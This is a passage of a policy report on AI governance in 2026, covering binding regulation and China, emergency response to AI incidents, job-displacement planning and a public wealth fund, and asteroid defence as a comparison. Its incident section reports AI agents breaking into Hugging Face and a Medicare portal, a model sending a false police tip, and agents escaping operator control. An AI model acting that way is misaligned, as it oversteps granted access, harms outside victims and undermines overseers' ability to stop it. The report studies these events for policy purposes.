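Opponents of binding rules worry most about losing to China. Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent argues that keeping American companies ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. If an American law delayed every new model by six months and Chinese developers carried on, the US could lose much of its lead without making the world safer.

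How serious this is depends on the law. Companies already did most of what SB 53 requires, so it mainly adds paperwork and probably prevents less harm than a stricter law would. A compulsory pause would be far more expensive, and its supporters need an answer about China. Their best answer is verification, which the current dialogue with China doesn't provide. Some binding rules could also protect the American lead. Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before training more powerful ones, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model.

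Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to write good standards. Anthropic has admitted that its tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous, and a law requiring today's tests might make companies waste effort on bad ones. A threshold of 10^26 operations may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

Legislators have tried to make the rules flexible. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and the EU's Code relies on current best practice instead of a fixed list of tests. Flexible rules are harder to enforce, because a company can argue about what they require. But Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year ban on new state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the same objection applies to waiting three years for better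 standards.

The computing thresholds make it unlikely for now that big companies will use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. This is a common worry because big companies can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs nearly $140 million, and a company that can spend that much on one model can afford to write a safety report. The cost will fall as chips improve, but California's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

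Large companies may have more influence over what counts as adequate safety. California's working groups on standards for verifiers must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The companies can also pay the verifiers who assess them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Excluding the engineers would leave out many of the people who understand the models best, and California has set aside no public money for the assessments. But verifiers with only a few large clients would face the same pressure as Enron's auditors did and as evaluators invited in by AI companies do.

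## Emergency response to AI incidents

AI companies' agents got into the systems of outside organisations several times in 2026, and the companies sometimes took months to notice or to tell the victims. Britain and the United States have since issued guidance or promised money, but there is no public sign that either government has practised stopping an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control.

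### What an emergency system needs

Suppose an AI agent that a company is testing gets into a hospital's computers on a Saturday night. Someone at the company or the hospital has to notice. If the hospital notices first, its staff see only an intruder and need a way to find out whose it is. If the company notices first, it has to tell the hospital, and probably also a government agency that can warn other hospitals.

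Somebody then has to take charge, because the company may want to keep the agent running to study it while the hospital wants it stopped at once. Whoever takes charge needs the legal power to order a shutdown, in case the company refuses. The company, the hospital and whoever is in charge will act faster if they have rehearsed together. Afterwards the hospital has to restore its systems, and someone has to decide when the company may run similar agents again.

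An emergency system needs detection, notification, someone in charge, legal power, rehearsal and recovery. A failure early on can make the rest useless, since an official can't use her power to stop an agent if nobody tells her about it for three months. Good reporting isn't enough, because a government could receive every report on time and still have nobody to send. Slides from a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat a formal report to a government body as separate from the response itself.

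### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI was the company best placed to stop the agents, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it didn't find out that they were probably its own until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

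The other case began earlier but took much longer to become known. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

When OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack, the Australian access was already 32 days old. OpenAI then had an obvious reason to search its records for similar cases, but it didn't tell Australia for another 52 days. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time OpenAI spent finding the access and how much deciding what to do about it.

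Starting in January, New York will require companies to report an AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it has happened. This deadline puts much less pressure on a company that hasn't looked for a breach than on one that knows about a breach and keeps quiet. Under the AI laws in New York, California and the EU, companies report incidents to government bodies, which would still have to warn the victim.

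Other companies have also been slow to detect or confirm incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga said that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. The executive also said that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

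He wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by AI agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. He himself counted more than 80 cases in total. Mitiga sells help with security incidents, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the delays he cites are specific enough for the companies to dispute.

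OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's October article *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. The article also reported that none of the companies that failed to contain their agents had yet been punished.

Both incidents were easier to handle than a severe loss of control would be, because OpenAI could act against its agents once it found out. Neither showed what would happen if a company knew what its system was doing but couldn't stop it.

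### Who could order a shutdown

Governments have more power over AI products than over AI experiments. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline in the summer, and the European Commission can order a model off the EU market. But OpenAI was still training or testing the agents in both incidents, so withdrawing a product from sale wouldn't have stopped them. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal officials shut down such systems, but Congress has passed neither.

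Speed is another difficulty. The British government thinks serious incidents involving agents could unfold faster and have wider effects than its existing emergency arrangements can handle, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. If an agent can spread within minutes, an official who needs an hour to consult lawyers will probably act too late. The company would have to carry out the first shutdown, perhaps automatically, and the official's power would matter more if the company hesitated or wanted to restart too soon.

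It is also unclear who would take charge in the US. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits or oversight. Under the guidance, companies should make any legally required reports to bodies such as CISA and law enforcement, then voluntarily inform NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to The National Law Review.

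No public plan seems to name the official who would run the response after those offices learned of an incident. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force coordinates AI policy, which is a different job from managing an emergency.

### American planning before and after July

American officials had started to plan for AI incidents by 2024, about two years before the Hugging Face attack. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with industry to include AI in existing emergency procedures. The plan also mentioned "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to an incident.

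NIST held a workshop on the subject ten months later, on 14 May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data, and harm caused by AI systems, through either misuse or malfunction. Raunak and Cihon also asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. These were sensible questions, but the US government was still asking them two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

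In November, NIST published its report on the workshop, which had more than 400 participants. Participants found gaps in monitoring, reporting and evidence collection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted contracts to specify who must report an incident and to whom. This is difficult because one company may build the model, a second may sell access to it, and a third may run the computers. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce what went wrong, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions.

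NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, possibly adding a separate part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It also plans a forum where companies and officials can compare experiences, and has suggested that exercises could help them find gaps. These steps are useful groundwork, but they don't change the government's powers.

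### Britain's plans and the October Budget

Britain has promised more money. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI agents would breach the country's cyber defences. He said AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would help develop ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government would also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations against loss of control, and look at how they should report serious incidents and near misses.

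Nuala Polo, policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators of essential services. Such a duty would achieve little if the victim had to wait for the AI company to tell it what had happened, as in the Medicare case.

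Britain's work on prevention is further along. A government monitoring service has helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and two pilot schemes have used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 others. These fixes give an escaped agent fewer ways to break in, but they don't help anyone respond to one.

Early warning is more fragile because it depends on American cooperation. In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. AISI had regained access by the time of Narayan's speech and was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the American government could make the same request again, perhaps when Britain most needs the information.

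The Budget of 28 October included the following sums, besides AISI's extra funding, according to Professional Security (2026):

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Defend against biological threats |
| Cyber defences | £154 million | Strengthen protection against cyberattacks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Find and reduce weaknesses in the country's computer systems |
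| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Develop AI agents that defend against cyberattacks |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents |

These sums add up to £489 million, but the true total may be lower because the £154 million for cyber defences could include some of the smaller programmes. The trade association techUK puts the total for AI security at more than £415 million, which includes AISI's £120 million but excludes the £154 million and the National Agentic Security Unit. Neither account specifies how many years the money has to last.

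The biosecurity initiative includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute access to their models worth up to £200 million. Their offer is generous, though the companies can value that access at their own prices. The government will also depend on them for part of its defence against AI-enabled threats.

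Security minister Dan Jarvis called the National Cyber Shield "a generational endeavour" when he announced the idea in April, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. He described AI that could find and repair weak points at machine speed. The head of a security training company told Professional Security that nobody yet knows when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human oversight. A defensive agent that changes software in a hospital could malfunction, so the shield will need its own emergency plan.

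The National Agentic Security Unit comes closest to what was needed in the two incidents, although it has the smallest budget of the five. It has funding and a clear task, and could give victims one place to call. But the Budget coverage doesn't name anyone to run it or describe any power to enter a company, demand its records or switch off an agent. If the agent were running in an American data centre, the unit would have to ask the company or the US government for help. The unit also hasn't had time to rehearse anything yet.

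### The PHP emergency in October

A week before the Budget, governments handled a different kind of AI-related emergency fairly well. AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. PHP's programmers released a fix on 21 October, and the NSA told organisations to install it immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Authorities in Japan, Singapore and the EU and a platform linked to a Chinese ministry gave similar advice (The Straits Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code*, 2026). By the next day, government websites in countries including Australia, Finland and the Netherlands were offline while staff secured them.

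This response was quick because security agencies have warned people about software flaws for decades. A known group of programmers maintained PHP and could write a fix, and website owners could install it or disconnect their own computers without anyone's permission. Even so, the advice didn't reach everyone in time, and some sites may have stayed vulnerable for months. With an escaped agent, there may be no fix to install, and the people who can stop it may work for a company that hasn't yet realised the agent is its own.

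The same specialists would probably have to handle both kinds of emergency. The National Cyber Security Centre dealt with more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the year before Jarvis spoke, twice as many as in the previous year. Software flaws discovered worldwide in 2026 were also on track to reach about double the previous record. If an agent escaped during a week like the one in October, the specialists would have to divide their attention between it and the other incidents.

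### Exercises and RAND's games

The US government rehearsed some AI incidents with industry in two exercises run by CISA in 2024. The first brought together more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft building in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft plan for working with the government, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. These were proper rehearsals because many of the participants would have had to use the plan in a real incident. But the first exercise focused on incidents that compromise an AI system, whereas in July the AI agents were the attackers.

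The research institute RAND has explored a wider range of crises than loss of control alone. Between June 2025 and February 2026, it ran 26 games in which AGI had advanced faster than governments' ability to manage it, and players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses. Each game used one of five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. Another was about business and civil society, and RAND called the other two "Cyber Surprise" and "Remote Control". RAND paid for the games partly with gifts from donors who also fund AI safety, including Coefficient Giving.

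Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND also ran seven two-hour games about social conflict. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China used an online influence campaign to exploit Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard form so that researchers could compare the games.

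In the game described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players struggled to work out who was responsible for the attacks in time to respond, because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage overlapped. *Infinite Potential* concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the AI systems involved. The US and its allies also lacked ways to identify an attacker and respond together.

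To fill these gaps, RAND recommended that the government learn more about what AI companies are building, write response plans in advance, and decide who leads when a crisis crosses state borders. It also wanted the government to treat public trust as a matter of national security, partly by helping workers retrain.

Games like these are more useful for finding missing procedures than for predicting events. If several groups of players can't work out which agency should act, the procedure is probably unclear, and officials can fix that with little effort before a crisis. But the organisers wrote the Chinese campaign into the scenario, so the games aren't evidence of how likely one is. Players may also struggle to identify the attacker partly because they have two hours and only the information the organisers give them. Real officials could consult intelligence agencies, though they would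 also have far more at stake.

Players in RAND's exercise concluded that hostile messages succeeded because recipients already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This may be right, but it needs particular caution because the players were guessing how the public would react. A survey or an experiment would be better evidence.

A research game also prepares the country less than a drill for the people who would respond to a real incident. A law student playing the secretary of defence may spot a serious gap, but the real secretary gets no practice from it. The games count as concrete preparation only if someone in government uses the results to write a plan and then rehearses it.

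### The CNAS recommendations

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the think tank CNAS, Egan, Michaels and Withers had already identified several of these gaps. They argued that the US government needed to get better at noticing new dangers from AI, changing policy quickly, and responding to incidents. They accepted the Trump administration's view that heavy regulation could hold back American companies. But they thought waiting for conclusive evidence of danger would be a mistake, because safeguards take time to build and a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

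They expected voluntary information-sharing by AI companies to become inadequate as the companies had more to lose from being open, and they wanted officials to have a plan ready for compulsory testing and reporting in case voluntary cooperation failed. Almost a year later, the federal guidance still asked companies to share details of control incidents voluntarily. OpenAI's 84-day delay in telling Australia is consistent with the prediction, though one case can't show that the company delayed because it had more to lose from being open.

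One set of recommendations is that AI companies help update CISA's response plans, that officials, companies and nonprofits hold regular joint exercises, and that the US discuss real-time incident response with other countries, including adversaries. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a first step toward those discussions.

Egan and her co-authors also proposed a mechanism for reviewing incidents afterwards. METR and Redwood Research both published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August, but Redwood investigated at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI could have chosen not to ask. An airline, by contrast, can't prevent an official investigation of a crash. The same problem affects recovery. OpenAI decided for itself when to restart the training it had paused over the summer, and no law required a government official to confirm that restarting was safe.

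## Government planning for jobs, income and long-term change

If AI took over a large share of paid work, the change would last for decades, and governments would have to find new ways to support people who now live on wages. In 2026 the US and Britain each set up a body to study AI's wider effects, but neither can pay or retrain anyone. The boldest ideas, such as paying every citizen a share of AI profits, are still proposals.

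### The US Super Intelligence Force

When President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, he said many people thought AI was "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is close to the definition of transformative AI, but the Force has so far concentrated on security rather than on planning for the whole economy.

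Its members are senior. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government. Bessent, Wiles and Sacks were involved in the summer's decisions about Anthropic's models.

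The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to Trump (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the 120 days run from the announcement. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches to the government.

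The Force itself can only coordinate and recommend. Its charter limits it to existing legal powers and leaves AI risk mainly for companies to manage. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. But some members have powers of their own. Clayton said that the Justice Department or the FTC, which Ferguson runs, would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies.

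The leaders have used this position to pressure companies. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, they warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They didn't specify a penalty.

On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed on dates with them. By the end of the year, each company is supposed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is still voluntary,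 but anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

Planning for jobs is a much smaller part of this work. The Force has committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The Department of Labor will handle effects on workers and the economy, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. This is sensible, since the department already oversees unemployment insurance and training schemes, but it leaves the group closest to the president without a committee on what may be AI's largest economic effect.

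Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority the new role would have, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The White House can extend the Force's work beyond 120 days or move it to an agency. If it does neither, the members will take what they learned in preparing the report back to their other duties in February.

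### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has given the Pentagon a more explicit duty to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, required the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

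The committee's senior officials are supposed to forecast how AI will develop, assess what adversaries are doing, and plan for systems that approach AGI. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold say these officials will use the committee to write Pentagon policy on evaluating and governing such systems. The 2020 law on AI mentioned AGI only as a subject on which outside experts could advise the president. Section 1535 assigns the subject to officials who also run the organisation that would have to respond to AGI.

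There is no public sign that the committee has met. If the Pentagon set it up on time, the committee should have held at least two meetings by early December. The lack of public information is weak evidence that it hasn't met, because military officials have good reasons to discuss AGI in private. The January report will be better evidence.

If the defence secretary adopts the committee's policies, they could change which AI systems the military buys and how much control it gives those systems. The policies wouldn't bind an AI company developing a model for civilian customers. The committee also isn't meant to plan for civilian unemployment, so it fills only the military part of the gap.

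### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced Britain's AI Economics Institute in March 2026 to monitor AI's effects on productivity and employment, according to LBC's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to ‘come to the UK’*. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs it. In October HM Treasury promised an additional £23 million over three years, or about £7.7 million a year, for the institute's research on productivity, growth, jobs and living standards.

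The institute wants to combine information that companies and the government now hold separately. An AI company may know which businesses use its models and for what, while the tax authority knows who works for each business and what each worker earns. If researchers link the two, they can check whether firms that adopted AI cut more jobs than similar firms that didn't, and whether the people who left found other work at the same pay.

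This would be useful because an ordinary recession also destroys jobs. A government that mistook AI's effects for a recession might wait for a recovery that never came, while one that mistook a recession for AI's effects might spend heavily on a problem that would soon have gone away. Johnson says companies including OpenAI and Anthropic haven't refused any data requests, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. The companies may become less willing to share data if the results embarrass them.

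The institute has a named head, money and a clear task, but it can only report. Ministers would decide whether to change benefits or taxes, and they have a strong interest in AI spreading quickly. In June the government announced more than £200 million to help businesses adopt AI and teach people to use it, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. That is almost nine times the institute's £23 million. The October package added £30 million for local partnerships, which will also support businesses and teach AI skills. Like the training that Congress supported in 2020, these schemes are based on the assumption that people will still have jobs in which to use AI.

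Britain's official budget forecasts also assume that AI will have fairly ordinary effects. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces them, expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year in the medium term, according to Head Topics. Over ten years, that would raise output per worker by about 2%. This is a reasonable central forecast, but preparing for transformative AI also means planning in case it is badly wrong. Britain raises much of its revenue from taxes on wages, so if wages fell sharply, the government would lose money just as more people needed its help.

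### Programmes that already help displaced workers

Some existing programmes, though not designed for transformative AI, can do what these new bodies can't. The EU has a fund for workers who lose their jobs in large restructurings, including, since 2021, those caused by automation. A national government can usually apply when a company and its suppliers dismiss at least 200 people within a few months. The EU then pays most of the cost of retraining them and helping them look for work.

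The fund suits a factory closure better than a slow change across the economy. If 10,000 small firms each dismissed one accountant, no firm would come near the threshold, although there are some exceptions for smaller groups of workers. It also can't help a graduate who wasn't hired because AI was cheaper.

Singapore's scheme avoids the first problem because it is for individuals. Since April 2025, people on low and middle incomes who lose their jobs involuntarily have been able to claim up to S$6,000 over six months while they train or look for work. The cause of the job loss doesn't matter, so claimants don't have to prove that AI was responsible.

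Both programmes are designed for people who can find another job. Retraining makes sense if AI replaces translators while hospitals are short of nurses, but it would help little if AI could also do most of the jobs people were training for. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a person's wages until they find work, but most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks, which is far too short if the work has gone for good.

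### OpenAI's proposals for taxes and benefits

OpenAI's April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* offered several ideas for this more extreme case. It suggested moving some taxation from wages to capital, so that government revenue would depend less on employment. It also proposed benefits that expand automatically when measures of job loss cross a threshold and shrink when conditions improve. Another idea was to test a four-day week without a pay cut, so that workers would receive some of the gains from AI as free time.

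The US already has a limited version of automatic benefits. When unemployment in a state rises far enough, people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits can receive another 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases. Congress could add a threshold based on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but officials would first need data like those the British institute is trying to collect.

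OpenAI has an interest in such proposals, because people may object less to AI if they expect to share the profits. The paper didn't commit OpenAI to paying any particular amount. But the proposals may still be good, and governments can judge them separately from the company's motives.

### How a public wealth fund would work

OpenAI's most ambitious proposal is a public wealth fund, which would invest on behalf of all citizens and could pay them the returns. People who own shares already benefit when AI companies become more valuable, and the fund would extend that benefit to people who own none. The Windfall Clause also aimed to share AI profits, but it would have collected money only after companies had earned those profits, whereas a fund could own assets beforehand.

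AI companies could give the fund new shares, at the expense of existing shareholders, who would each own a smaller part of the company. The government could instead put in tax revenue, or borrow money to buy shares. How to finance the fund is the hardest part of the plan, but OpenAI left it for governments and AI companies to settle together.

Suppose American AI companies are worth $5 trillion in total and give the fund 5% of their shares. The fund then owns $250 billion of shares. If it pays out 4% of its value each year, split equally among 340 million people, each person gets about $29 a year. The table shows what happens if the companies' value changes. All these numbers are invented.

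| Companies' total value | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, after a crash | $50 billion | $6 |
| $5 trillion, as at the start | $250 billion | $29 |
| $50 trillion, after a boom | $2.5 trillion | $294 |

Even after a tenfold rise, the payments would be far too small to replace anyone's wages. To pay each person $10,000 a year, the fund would need about $85 trillion, seventeen times the starting value of all the companies in the example. A fund could become that large only if it owned much more than 5%, or if AI made the whole economy vastly richer and the fund owned a broad range of businesses. OpenAI suggested investing in companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

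If AI profits stay ordinary, the outcome depends on how the government got the fund's shares. If the companies donated them, citizens receive a small payment and the public loses nothing. If the government borrowed $250 billion at 4% interest to buy them, it owes $10 billion a year, which is the same amount the fund pays out. Citizens then get $29 each but pay the same amount in taxes to cover the interest. After a crash, the fund would be worth only $50 billion, and the government would still owe $250 billion.

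Alaska has run a fund of this kind since the 1970s, investing part of the state's oil revenue, and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. This shows that equal payments are practical and can be popular. However, Alaska already owned much of the oil, whereas a government that wants shares in AI companies has to get them through taxes, purchases or negotiation. The dividend has also been vulnerable to politics, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget shortfall.

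A public wealth fund would divide its money equally, so someone who lost a $70,000 salary to AI would get the same payment as someone whose shares in AI companies had made them rich. Governments would still need to provide benefits for people who lost their jobs. People in other countries would get nothing from an American fund, even if American AI had replaced them at work.

The fund could also make governments less willing to act on safety. If every voter received a payment that depended on AI companies' profits, a minister who delayed a dangerous model would reduce those payments. A fund holding shares across the whole economy would have less of this problem, though it would pay out less if most of the gains went to a few AI companies.

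### The case against planning now

Planning for an uncertain technology can waste money or commit a government to bad policy. In the early 1960s many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment, and in 1964 Congress created a national commission to study it. By the time the commission reported in 1966, unemployment had fallen below 4%. The commission concluded that automation displaced particular workers but was not about to make human work obsolete. If Congress had rebuilt the welfare system in 1964 because it expected most jobs to disappear, the new system would have been designed for mass unemployment that didn't occur.

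Bad policies are also hard to remove once people depend on them. A government that promised everyone a large income from future AI profits would have to break the promise or raise other taxes if the profits never came. Retraining schemes can fail by teaching people skills that AI acquires before they finish the course. Any plan that slowed American companies would also face the objection, shared by Clayton and Bessent, that the US would be less safe if it lost its lead.

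These arguments are strong against expensive, irreversible commitments but much weaker against measures that cost little if AI falls short of expectations, which Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress call "low-regret" in the title of their 23 recommendations. The 1964 commission is a fair example, because it cost very little and gave Congress better evidence. Britain's institute would still produce useful research on productivity if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Benefits that start automatically when job losses reach a threshold would cost almost nothing extra if losses stayed below it, although an ordinary recession could trigger them if the threshold were badly chosen.

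Some have also called for a European AGI preparedness report. This would be another of the easier measures to adopt, since a report commits nobody to a policy. Its value would depend on whether the European Commission or national governments assigned anyone to carry out its recommendations.

Systems that let states quickly pay the right amount to the right people are perhaps the clearest case of preparation for transformative AI that would also help in the next recession or pandemic. When the pandemic closed much of the American economy in March 2020, Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs. Many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits. Many people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any money.

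## How the effort compares with preparation for asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Governments now spend more on testing AI models than on the UN bodies that oversee some older threats, and AI is now subject to binding laws, which it was not in 2022. But the best of the older systems have inspectors with a legal right of entry, or warning levels that governments agreed on in advance, and AI has little of either. The older systems are also weaker than one might expect. Countries that experts had rated best prepared for a pandemic did badly in 2020, and the secretariat for the treaty against biological weapons has a staff of about four.

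### Asteroids

Asteroid defence is cheap and well organised, and NASA pays for much of it. NASA's planetary defence budget was $166.0 million in fiscal 2022 (NASA, 2022) and $296.7 million in fiscal 2024 (NASA, *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary*, 2025). Most of the money goes to one space telescope, NEO Surveyor. Without the telescope and a deflection test called DART, the budget was about $42 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, which is still four times what Congress gives CAISI.

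Planetary defence also has unusual political protection. For fiscal 2026 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget to little more than half its 2024 level, but requested a slight increase for planetary defence, to $304.2 million. Congress gave the telescope $300.0 million, about $34 million more than the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The total for planetary defence was still unknown in April, when the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) noted that NASA had not released its spending plan for the year. The White House expected the planetary defence budget to fall to $81.0 million in 2028, when spending on the telescope drops.

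NASA needs the NEO Surveyor telescope, which it plans to launch in September 2027, partly because it missed a legal deadline. In 2005 Congress gave it 15 years to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, which are big enough to devastate a region. There are about 25,000 of them, and astronomers have found fewer than half, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. Telescopes on the ground tend to miss asteroids that are very dark or that appear close to the Sun. NEO Surveyor will look for their heat instead.

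NASA has also tested a way to deflect an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. NASA's minimum goal was to shorten that orbit by 73 seconds. The crash shortened it by about 33 minutes, according to NASASpaceFlight's *Blue Origin Unveils NEO Hunter* (2026).

The test worked far better than required, but the same impact would not deflect every asteroid far enough. It changed the speed of Dimorphos by roughly 2.7 millimetres a second. Multiplied over ten years, that change would move a lone asteroid about 850 kilometres, and perhaps three times as far once the effect on its orbit builds up. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so deflecting a threatening asteroid the size of Dimorphos might take several spacecraft or more than ten years' warning. That is a good reason to spend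 most of the budget on searching for asteroids.

No government keeps a deflection spacecraft ready to launch. Other methods, such as the ion beam that the space company Blue Origin proposed in March 2026, have not been tried on an asteroid. The European Space Agency has sent a spacecraft, Hera, to examine the results of the crash. Its findings should help engineers predict how other asteroids would respond to being hit. By mid-November Hera had taken pictures from 60 kilometres away, according to The Planetary Society's *Legacies and impacts* (2026).

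### How the asteroid warning worked in 2025

The warning system had its first real use in January 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December, and further observations showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, had already agreed that it would issue a formal notification if the chance of impact passed 1%, and that planning on the ground should begin if it passed 10%. According to a meeting summary by IAWN (2025), its steering committee decided only after the first notification to issue another if the chance for 2024 YR4 rose above 10%.

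IAWN issued the first notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), on 29 January. It gave the chance of impact as 1.3%, along with the date and the regions at risk. It went to the UN's space office and to a group of space agencies, chaired by ESA, that plans missions against asteroids. ESA explained that if the chance stayed above 1%, the group would advise the UN and might start comparing options for a spacecraft.

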